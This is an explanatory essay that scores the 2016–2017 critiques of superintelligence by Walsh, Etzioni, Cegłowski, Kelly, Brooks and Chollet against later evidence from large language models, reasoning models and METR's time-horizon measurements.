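# How the 2016–2017 Technologist Critiques of Superintelligence Have Aged Since Large Language Models

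## What the critics of 2016–2017 claimed and how a claim is scored

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In 2016 and 2017, several well-known technologists argued in essays, talks and one conference paper that such a machine was impossible, very distant, or not worth worrying about. Most of them had built software or robots for a living. They were responding to a philosopher's bestselling book and the famous people who had endorsed it. Their claims are well suited to checking because they made them just before AI research changed direction.

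### The argument under attack

The core of the superintelligence argument is one paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good, a British mathematician, concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, with runaway growth in machine intelligence that would leave humans far behind. People now use the term recursive self-improvement for the loop in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems do the next round of improving.

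Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, which is too strong, because better machines lead to an explosion only if the gains do not shrink too quickly from one round to the next. The computer scientist Walsh (2016) gave a counterexample in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. If each round of redesign adds half as much as the round before, a machine that starts at 1 gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and keeps improving forever without reaching 2.

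Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, expanded Good's paragraph into a book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, treat it as the basis of the sub-discipline of AI risk. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He and Vincent Müller repeat this definition in their poll of experts, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

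Maciej Cegłowski thought the argument of Bostrom's book was silly, but his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), posted on his site Idle Words, gives one of its clearest short summaries. The talk reduces the argument to six premises. Thinking minds exist. Brains are ordinary matter, so in principle an engineer could copy what they do. Many other kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Computers are still far from their physical limits. An electronic mind would work at electronic speed. Whatever goals it had, it would want to improve itself, because a better AI is better at getting what it wants. If all six are granted, the result is a machine that quickly surpasses its designers, possibly over a weekend. Bostrom's worry is then that nothing guarantees such a machine's goals would resemble ours, and that by then nobody could correct them.

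Bostrom's book does not say when superintelligence will arrive. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell stressed this in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), their reply to one of the critics. They quoted Bostrom's disclaimer that his argument does not depend on a big breakthrough being close. A critic who shows only that superintelligence is far off has therefore not refuted Bostrom, though he may well have refuted some readers who took Bostrom to mean that it is close.

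### AI in 2017, and what came next

In June 2017 Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Slate Star Codex that deep learning had taken off and that AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten human champions at Go. Other neural networks sorted photographs into thousands of categories, or translated between major languages well enough to give the gist, but each system did only one job. Later that year AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go from scratch in three days of self-play and ended far above any human, though it could not label a photograph. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been arguing for the intelligence explosion since the 1990s, relied on AlphaGo Zero's success in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked.

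Also in June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural-network design that lets every word of a passage draw directly on every other word and that trains efficiently on many chips at once. Over the next few years, developers trained transformers on more and more text, which led to the large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict text on a very large body of writing, then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. One LLM could translate, summarise, answer questions and write code without a separate system for each task, though the quality was very uneven.

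Reasoning models arrived in 2024. These are LLMs trained to write out their working at length before they reply. They learn to do this largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Companies then began to sell agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task over many steps with little human input. Researchers compare all these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks.

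Most of the critics wrote before the transformer appeared, and two wrote a few months after. None of them had yet seen a transformer-based LLM, let alone a reasoning model or an LLM agent.

### The critics

Six critics wrote at enough length for their claims to be scored. This excludes Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, presented his paper at the AAAI conference in February 2016. He gave six arguments against a "technological singularity", by which he meant a machine redesigning itself so that its intelligence grows exponentially. He also predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. People who cite the paper's title tend to miss this prediction. Yampolskiy (2017) disagreed with Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* but stated the prediction fairly.

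Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published a survey of AI researchers in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016 as evidence that experts were not alarmed. His claim was about timing, and in remarks that Inverse reported, he called malevolent AI reasonable to think about on a time frame of 50 or 100 years. In 2020 he added a list of warning signs, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* includes the list.

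Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking service Pinboard, spoke at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016. About half of the talk is about machines, and the rest is about people who believe in superintelligence. He thought the belief led to megalomania, served as a substitute religion, and let billionaires think they are Batman. No fact about AI systems could settle these claims about believers, so they get no score.

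Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published his essay in the online magazine Backchannel on 25 April 2017. Kelly listed five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI, said that no evidence supported any of them, and countered them with five "heresies".

Roboticist Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot and once ran MIT's AI laboratory. Brooks (2017), an essay posted on 7 September, describes seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. He thought human-level AI was possible in principle but much further away than most pundits believed. On 1 January 2018 he published *My Dated Predictions*, a long table of forecasts running to 2050. It falls a day outside the period, but it belongs with the essay and makes his predictions easier to check than those of anyone else on either side.

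François Chollet, then a Google engineer and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published his essay on Medium in November 2017. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. It says that intelligence is situational, that our environment, not our brain, is the present bottleneck, and that most human intelligence sits outside the brain, in civilisation. Mind Matters (2018) reported that he forecast steady, linear progress.

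Together, the critics made about fifteen claims specific enough to check. They claimed that some things were impossible, that others were absent at the time of writing, and that others would be slow.

| Critic | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh | Superhuman machines will not set off runaway growth | Impossible, softened to "improbable" |
| Walsh | Learning systems do not improve their own learning algorithms | Absent now |
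| Etzioni | Superintelligence is more than 25 years away | Slow |
| Etzioni | Certain warning signs will come before human-level AI | Slow |
| Cegłowski | An AI on a server could not make people do what it wants | Impossible, softened to "might struggle" |
| Cegłowski | A complex mind would not chase one simple goal | Impossible, softened to "likely" |
| Cegłowski | Nobody can test the risk by experiment | Absent now |
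| Kelly | No mind is general-purpose, and a broad one cannot beat specialised ones | Impossible |
| Kelly | Only the inputs to AI grow exponentially | Absent now |
| Kelly | Thinking alone does not produce discoveries | Impossible without experiments, slow with them |
| Brooks | No program understands a page of code as well as a first-month student | Absent now |
| Brooks | AI will consist of point solutions "for a long, long time" | Slow |
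| Brooks | New technology spreads more slowly than people expect | Slow |
| Chollet | Intelligence depends on its situation, so none is general | Impossible |
| Chollet | Self-improving AI will bring linear progress and no explosion | Impossible, or only implausible |

### The scoring rule

The scorer takes each claim as its author published it, with its date, and lets neither side improve it afterwards. Establishing the exact wording can be difficult. Chollet's essay circulates as *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, but the Lifeboat Foundation's repost is titled *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. A single intelligence explosion would refute the first title but not the second, which claims only that one is unlikely.

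Words also change meaning. Brooks once wrote on Twitter that people had reached the Moon without AI or machine learning. Readers replied that the spacecraft used Kalman filtering, which estimates position from noisy readings, and that this was machine learning. Brooks thought this absurd and predicted that people would treat his forecasts the same way, insisting that things he had called distant had already happened. Each claim is therefore scored using the meanings its words had when the critic made it.

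The next step is to sort each claim by kind, because different kinds are proved wrong in different ways. A single counterexample refutes a claim that something is impossible, but no number of years without one can prove it. A claim that something doesn't exist yet is only about the time of writing. Brooks could be right that in September 2017 no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and still be wrong in everything he inferred from it about the future. A claim that progress will be slow can be proved wrong only if it includes a date. Brooks gave dates, in the form "no earlier than" one year or "by" another, and a rule for scoring them. His *Predictions Scorecard* counts "no earlier than 2019" as correct if the event had not happened by the end of 2018.

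The next step is to name the evidence that would count against the claim, ideally before looking for it. Nobody scoring in 2026 can do this entirely without bias, because they already know some of what has happened since. The best protection is to use the critic's own test wherever the text contains one.

Each claim then gets two scores, one for its literal wording and one for its strongest reading, meaning the most defensible version that the author's text of the time supports. A reading devised after ChatGPT to rescue the claim does not qualify. Kelly, for example, calls superhuman AI a myth, but near the end he grants that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of singularity is "greater than zero". The strongest reading of his claim is therefore that superhuman AI is highly unlikely.

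Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A claim is overtaken if evidence against it has appeared, whether it was false from the start or was true in 2017 and no longer is. It partly holds if one specific part has survived and another has not. It holds if it has had a fair chance to fail and has not. It is not yet testable if its date is still in the future or if nobody can say what would count against it. The same rules apply to claims by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the others the critics were arguing with.

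### A worked example: Etzioni's survey

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, the main American AI society, sent one question to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016. It asked them when we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from science to social skills and general wisdom. Eighty fellows answered. None chose "in the next 10 years", six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

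The ten-year part of the claim is that superintelligence would not arrive by March 2026. A single system that beat the best people in practically every field before then would count against it, but beating them only at Go or mathematics would not be enough. No such system appeared, so this part holds as literally worded. The leading models of March 2026 outdid most specialists at some kinds of written and technical work but still made mistakes on things that ordinary people do without thinking.

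The critics deserve little credit for being right about this, though, because a correct forecast counts for more when someone serious had predicted otherwise. Bostrom had not predicted superintelligence by 2026, and he had written that his own expert surveys put too little probability on late dates.

Etzioni relied on the larger figure from the survey, the 74 of 80 respondents who said either "never" or "more than 25 years". He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On the strongest reading, he claimed that superintelligence would not arrive before March 2041. That claim is not yet testable, although superintelligence arriving sooner, in 2032 for example, would refute it early.

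The survey does not support the headline conclusion that experts do not think AI is a threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that respondents were never asked about a threat. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years", and he was plainly worried.

### How a vague claim gets away

At the end of his AI predictions, Brooks wrote that the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence, with no real ideas on how to get to 5%. He didn't say what the percentages measured, and he immediately admitted that he had made them up. They were a joke that conveyed his mood, but they can't be tested, because no machine that anyone could build would show that the right figure had been 3%.

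Arguments about growth have the same problem, though less obviously. Walsh noted that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale. If a measure of machine ability starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches $2^t$ after $t$ years, but its base-2 logarithm is $t$, which plots as a straight line. The same progress is exponential on one scale and linear on the other. No evidence can therefore refute Chollet's forecast of linear progress, or the opposite forecast, until someone specifies the scale.

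The proponents made untestable claims at least as often as the critics did. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report written for policy makers, concluded that some of the proposed "singularities" were implausible or incoherent. Brooks complained that once people imagine a future technology powerful enough to be indistinguishable from magic, nothing they say about it can be falsified. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb, quoted by BioEdge, has this defect. He added that if we hold the device to our ear "we can hear a faint ticking sound", but he did not say when the bomb would go off or what evidence would show that it was not ticking.

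## Kelly's claim that no mind is general-purpose

Kevin Kelly's first two "heresies" claim that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones. These are the most ambitious claims any of the critics made. If both are true, there is no such thing as superintelligence, and nobody needs to argue about when it will arrive.

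Kelly uses animals to argue that intelligence has many dimensions. Bostrom's book plots intelligence on a single line from small animals up to geniuses, like loudness in decibels. Kelly asks where an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel or a whale would go on that line, and nobody knows. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is bad at most other mental tasks. Kelly expects machine minds to vary in the same way, each excelling in its own area.

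Kelly draws on engineering to argue that general minds are limited. A Swiss army knife does many jobs passably and none very well, because improving it for one job makes it worse for another. Kelly thinks the same trade-off applies to minds. He says human minds look general to us only because we have met so few other kinds.

### "Smarter" without a single scale

Kelly is right that animals can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, but it doesn't follow that "smarter" is meaningless. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to him on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), uses the example of center field in baseball. The job takes running, throwing, judging pitches, and hitting with both accuracy and power. Every major-league center fielder is better than the post's author at each of these skills, and so is vastly better at the job.

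We can compare the intelligence of two minds without a single scale. Mind A is smarter than mind B if A does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. Many pairs, including the squirrel and the human, can't be ranked this way, but some can. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence makes this kind of comparison across virtually all domains. A better objection than Kelly's came from a commenter on the Princeton CITP post, who said that we know what skills a center fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. The lack of a list makes the comparison hard to carry out, but not meaningless.

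### The no-free-lunch argument

François Chollet tried to derive a similar conclusion from mathematics. In his 2017 essay, he argued that the "no free lunch" theorem shows there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.

Coin flips show why the theorem is true. Suppose a rule has to predict each of $n$ flips from the flips before it. The theorem gives equal weight to all $2^n$ possible sequences. Among the sequences that share any given opening, such as three heads in a row, exactly half continue with heads and half with tails. Every rule, however sophisticated, is therefore right half the time on average, the same as random guessing.

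The theorem covers "all possible problems", and almost all of those sequences are patternless noise. Our world does not draw from them at random. If it did, seeing a thousand heads in a row would not help you predict the next flip. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes in his reply for MIRI, thought that citing the theorem to establish limits on AI was "not a promising sign".

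Yudkowsky then worked through an example. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias, on the assumption that every bias is equally likely at the start. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

Before any flips, this is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, which leaves a 1/6 chance of tails.

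A specialist rule, by contrast, might always give a 73% chance of heads. For a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, that is correct from the first flip. Laplace's rule needs data to get close, but after 146 heads in 200 flips it gives 147/202, or 72.8%. If the coin instead lands heads 7% of the time, the specialist rule still gives 73%, however many flips are observed. After 14 heads in 200 flips, Laplace's rule gives 15/202, or 7.4%.

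A person is more general than Laplace's rule. If the flips run heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a 1/3 chance of heads for every flip, while a person spots the cycle and soon predicts each flip almost perfectly. It therefore makes sense to call one predictor more general than another, provided both are tested on the kinds of patterns our world tends to produce. Yudkowsky makes the same point about animals. He says people, unlike octopuses, can work on the Moon because the human ability to learn from experience carries over to places where no human ancestor ever lived.

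I think this means the theorem doesn't count against general intelligence. It doesn't refute Kelly's claim, though, because the specialist did win on its own coin, if only for the first few dozen flips. Only experiments can show how much worse a general system does than a specialist, and for how long.

### General models against specialised ones

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and to the writer Erik Hoel, accepts that nobody can optimise everything at once but denies that the limit is anywhere near human ability. Evolution made brains that run on little energy, fit through a birth canal and keep their owners socially accepted, and an engineer can trade all of that away. In people, mental abilities mostly rise together, whereas Hoel had compared them to sliders, where raising one mostly lowers others.

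OpenAI ran something close to a direct test. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three OpenAI systems on programming contest problems, which a computer can grade. The first, o1, was a general reasoning model. The second, o1-ioi, was o1 with more training on programming and a procedure that engineers built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students. The procedure split each problem into its subtasks, generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, grouped the programs that behaved alike, and chose up to 50 to submit. The third, o3, was a later general model without a contest procedure of this kind.

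| System | Type | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 points, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | General | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi | Tuned for the contest | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | General, later | 2724 | 395.64 |

On CodeForces, a website where programmers compete for ratings, o3's rating of 2724 placed it above 99.8% of competitors. At the IOI, a gold medal required about 360 out of 600 points. The tuned system finished at the 49th percentile, while o3, the general model, would have won gold. During training, o3 had also learned on its own to write a slow but simple program and use it to check the answers of a faster one.

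The specialist did lose, but the comparison was uneven. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1 and on more recent data, and ran it on the IOI problems after the contest was over. With the base model unchanged, specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points. Cameras follow the same pattern. A phone today takes better pictures than a dedicated digital camera did in 1995, but a dedicated camera made today still takes better pictures than the phone. Kelly's trade-off is real when the budget and the state of the art are fixed, but in AI neither has stayed fixed for long.

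People who want to win programming contests still use specialised systems. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, took gpt-oss-120b, an openly downloadable general model, and added a system for generating, grouping and ranking many solutions. The combination reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes further specialisation, through extra training on contest problems and then a separate model built for IOI 2026. Both projects started with a language model and narrowed it, whereas the systems Kelly had in mind in 2017 were specialised from the start.

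Some of the older single-task systems remain unbeaten. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) classed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and DeepMind's AlphaFold together as systems far beyond human level at a single task. Today's chess engines are rated above 3,500 on the computer-chess lists, against a human record of 2,882, though the comparison is rough because the two scales use different pools of players. Nobody has shown a general language model playing anywhere near the engines' level unaided. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 out of 100 in the field's 2020 blind test, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. The best way for a general model to predict a protein's structure is to run AlphaFold.

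Kelly worded the claim in two ways. He first wrote that "You can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions", but o3 did that, so the literal claim no longer holds. He then made the milder claim that a do-everything mind can't do *everything* as well as specialists can. This is the strongest reading, and it holds. But it is much less comforting than Kelly supposed, because the fear was about machines that outperform people. A general AI that loses to a chess engine may still beat every human at chess, and it can run the engine if it needs to win.

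### One factor or many?

If mental abilities had nothing in common, a model's score in mathematics would not help predict its score in general knowledge. Psychologists have studied this question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a shared factor, which he called *g*. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that factor analysis separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. Researchers apply it to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

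Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 language models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. A single factor accounts for 90% of the variance in the standardized scores, compared with the usual 40 to 60% for human test batteries. Larger samples of models give lower figures that are still above the human range. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Ilić and Gignac, whose 2024 study Krakauer cites, found about 66% for 591 models on twelve.

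Language models can therefore be ranked on a single scale, unlike Kelly's parrot and octopus. On Krakauer's scale, Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0, GPT-3.5 Turbo 14, GPT-4 58 and o1-preview 100. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, also depends on being able to rank models this way.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks, though, has causes other than general ability. Later models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across a few years of releases. The models also learn from much the same text, and their developers aim at the same well-known tests. The 156-model study warns that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that an older analysis of 29 models, by Burnell and colleagues, found separate factors for comprehension,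 language modelling and reasoning, although comprehension and reasoning were correlated at 0.51.

The share of variance that the main factor doesn't explain may also be growing. In Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, a second factor explains 6.6% of the variance and separates arithmetic and coding from harder mathematics and science. On a set of four benchmarks, the main factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Kelly would have predicted this. But the later group has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

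A more basic limit of these studies is that they compare models with one another, while Kelly was comparing machines with people. Models can share a strong common factor and still have very uneven abilities by human standards. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a knowledge test and 5, 10 and 15 on a test of spatial sense. The scores correlate perfectly, and one factor explains 100% of the variance. But if an ordinary person scores 50 on both tests, every model beats that person on knowledge and falls far short on spatial sense.

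So the many-dimensions claim partly holds as worded. Intelligence has more than one dimension, but "smarter than humans" still has a meaning. The claim holds on its strongest reading, that no single number ranks all kinds of mind, although one number ranks language models surprisingly well.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the best recent defence of Kelly's picture, without relying on his argument from trade-offs. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so two equally reasonable weighting schemes might give the same system quite different intelligence scores. On this view, general intelligence is a matter of breadth and comes in degrees.

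Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman ability with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Their example is an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone has altered the picture in ways people can't see. Critics have treated errors like this as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that optical illusions fool people in ways that might look just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. The same reasoning counts against the enthusiasts, since a high IQ score helps predict a person's other abilities because those abilities tend to go together in people, and we shouldn't assume that they go together in the same way in a machine.

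A model's ability can be uneven even within one narrow field. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three tasks from past IOI contests, each scored out of 100. On Prisoner Challenge, the model beat the average contestant by 28.60 points and fell only 10.24 short of the average gold medallist. On the other two, it scored below the average contestant and less than half of what the gold medallists scored. Its scores also fell with each newer task (2022, 2024 and 2025), but three tasks are too few to explain why. The model worked at medium effort and had a single attempt at each task, while the contestants had five hours and up to fifty submissions per task. The results are therefore a poor guide to GPT-5.5's best performance, but they do show how poorly its score on one task predicts its score on another, even within the same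 competition.

### "No one entity will do all we do better"

Separately from his theory of minds, Kelly predicted that groups of AIs would exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compared this with physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine yet beats an average person at everything he or she does.

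One machine that did so would refute Kelly. None exists, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that none will as long as human and AI architectures differ. But Kelly set no date, and nobody he was arguing with had promised such a machine by 2026, so his claim has had little chance to fail. It is not yet testable, either as worded or on the softer reading that such a machine is very unlikely.

The bigger problem is that the prediction rules out very little. Kelly wrote *all*, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers *virtually all* domains of interest. A machine that outclassed every scientist, general and investor but could not tie a shoelace would be consistent with Kelly's prediction, yet it would be a superintelligence by any standard that matters to the people who worry about one. It is also unclear what counts as one entity. A language model that calls on a chess engine,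 AlphaFold and a robot arm is internally a society of specialists, but anyone using it deals with a single system. Kelly describes human minds as societies of this kind, so he has little ground for refusing to count such a system as one entity.

### What Kelly has written since ChatGPT

Two years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Kelly wrote a short memo for *Wired*'s Middle East edition. In August 2025 he reposted it on his blog, The Technium, as *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), with a note that he thought it still held up. The memo repeats his 2017 position almost unchanged. Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single scale, that people should speak of AIs in the plural, and that there will be hundreds of other kinds of AI built for specialised tasks alongside the big consumer models.

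His tone had changed by September 2025. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, he still thought it very probable that intelligence is a compound of many simpler elements, and he had ChatGPT draw up a table of 49 of them. But he compared today's thinkers with the pioneers of electricity, most of whose theories were wrong, and predicted that everyone's current ideas about intelligence, including his own, would turn out to be "profoundly wrong".

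By February 2026 Kelly was describing language models in terms his 2017 essay had ruled out. *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026) divides human-like intelligence into knowledge reasoning, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning. He writes that LLMs already greatly exceed humans in knowledge reasoning, and that one model can supply "a whole country of PhD experts". An undated later post, *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, calls them "superhuman in their grasp of knowledge". A single model that outdoes people in every subject is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a Swiss army knife, which was supposed to do many things passably and none very well, even if one counts all book-learning as a single dimension.

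Kelly does not count this as a defeat, and he has a case. In the February post he says that the models lack a flawless grasp of the physical world and don't learn from use, so a correction made in one conversation is not retained in the next. Both gaps fit his earlier picture of minds that are extremely strong in one area and weak in others. *Why Are LLMs Smart?* also credits language models with solving the mathematics of protein folding, but the famous success there belongs to AlphaFold, a specialized system that would have been one of his best examples.

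None of these posts mentions the 2017 essay, so none formally retracts it. *Without a theory of intelligence*, another undated post, comes closest. Kelly still expects people to build separate minds for specific purposes, such as mathematical proofs, household robots and writing stories. He then lists what nobody knows about intelligence and asks whether it is "one dimension or many", answering, "We don't know that either." In 2017 he had said that it was many, and had concluded from this that "smarter than humans" means nothing. He no longer claims to know that premise, so he can't still draw the conclusion from it.

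## Kelly's claim that only the inputs to AI grow exponentially

Kevin Kelly's 2017 essay also disputes the assumption, made by people who expect superhuman AI, that machine intelligence is growing exponentially. Kelly found "zero evidence" of this, "no matter how you measure it". By exponential growth he meant that AI doubles in power at some regular interval. He thought that only the inputs, the resources people devote to AI, were growing like that, and that AI itself was not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten.

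Kelly had asked AI experts for evidence to the contrary. They told him that nobody had a metric for intelligence and that progress didn't work that way anyway. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, replied that AI improves by levels. Each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the last, but the ability to supply them is also growing exponentially, so AI reaches new levels at a steady pace.

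Kelly was right that linear progress is almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't rule out superintelligence. Steady progress could still get there eventually, and Kurzweil thought so few steps remained below the level of the human brain that he was comfortable with his date of 2029.

Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives a quick test for exponential growth, which is whether the growth is most naturally described by a percentage or a doubling time. Growth most naturally described as a fixed number of units a year is linear. A bank account that pays 1% a year, for example, grows exponentially because each year's interest is 1% of a larger balance, and it doubles in about 70 years.

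In 2017 nobody could apply this test to AI as a whole. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon got nearly full marks on each new benchmark, and researchers replaced it with a harder one whose scores weren't comparable. Two measures now each cover several years of models on a single scale. Progress is exponential on one and linear on the other.

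### METR's time horizon

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model itself is usually several times faster.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, describes the timing. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits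 a curve to the passes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds at half of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Real results vary more among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

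In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using an enlarged set of 228 tasks. These are some of them:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

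From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew by a factor of 214/3.5, or about 61, which is about 5.9 doublings ($\log_2 61 \approx 5.9$). The releases were 29 months apart, so each doubling took about 4.9 months.

METR fits its own trend line to all the models that were state of the art when they came out, not just two. It puts the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023, 89 days for those since 2024, and 196 days for the whole series, which starts with GPT-2 in 2019. Even at the slowest of these rates, the horizon grows almost 50-fold in three years, whereas Kelly saw no sign of even one doubling over that length of time.

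METR also found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A separate series, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months on different tasks, although its human completion times were estimated by a language model rather than measured.

### The measurement problem at the top of the scale

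On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so METR had overstated these models' horizons. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, while the doubling time since 2023 changed only from 131 days to about 129. If GPT-5's horizon in the calculation above were 20% shorter, the doubling time would rise only from 4.9 months to 5.2.

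The shortage of hard tasks weakened METR's estimates more than the correction did. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and only five of them had measured human completion times. None was longer than 30 hours. When a model solves most of the set, the results barely constrain the top of its curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66.

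The March analysis by METR (2026) shows how fragile that figure is. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When the analyst changed the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now be steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in the times recorded for humans may inflate the estimate by a quarter or more. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

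An error of a factor of two in either direction is far too small to erase a hundredfold rise. But it does mean the chart can't show whether progress sped up over a few months, or which of two recent models is ahead.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents new measurements that include much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

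### Tidy tasks and real work

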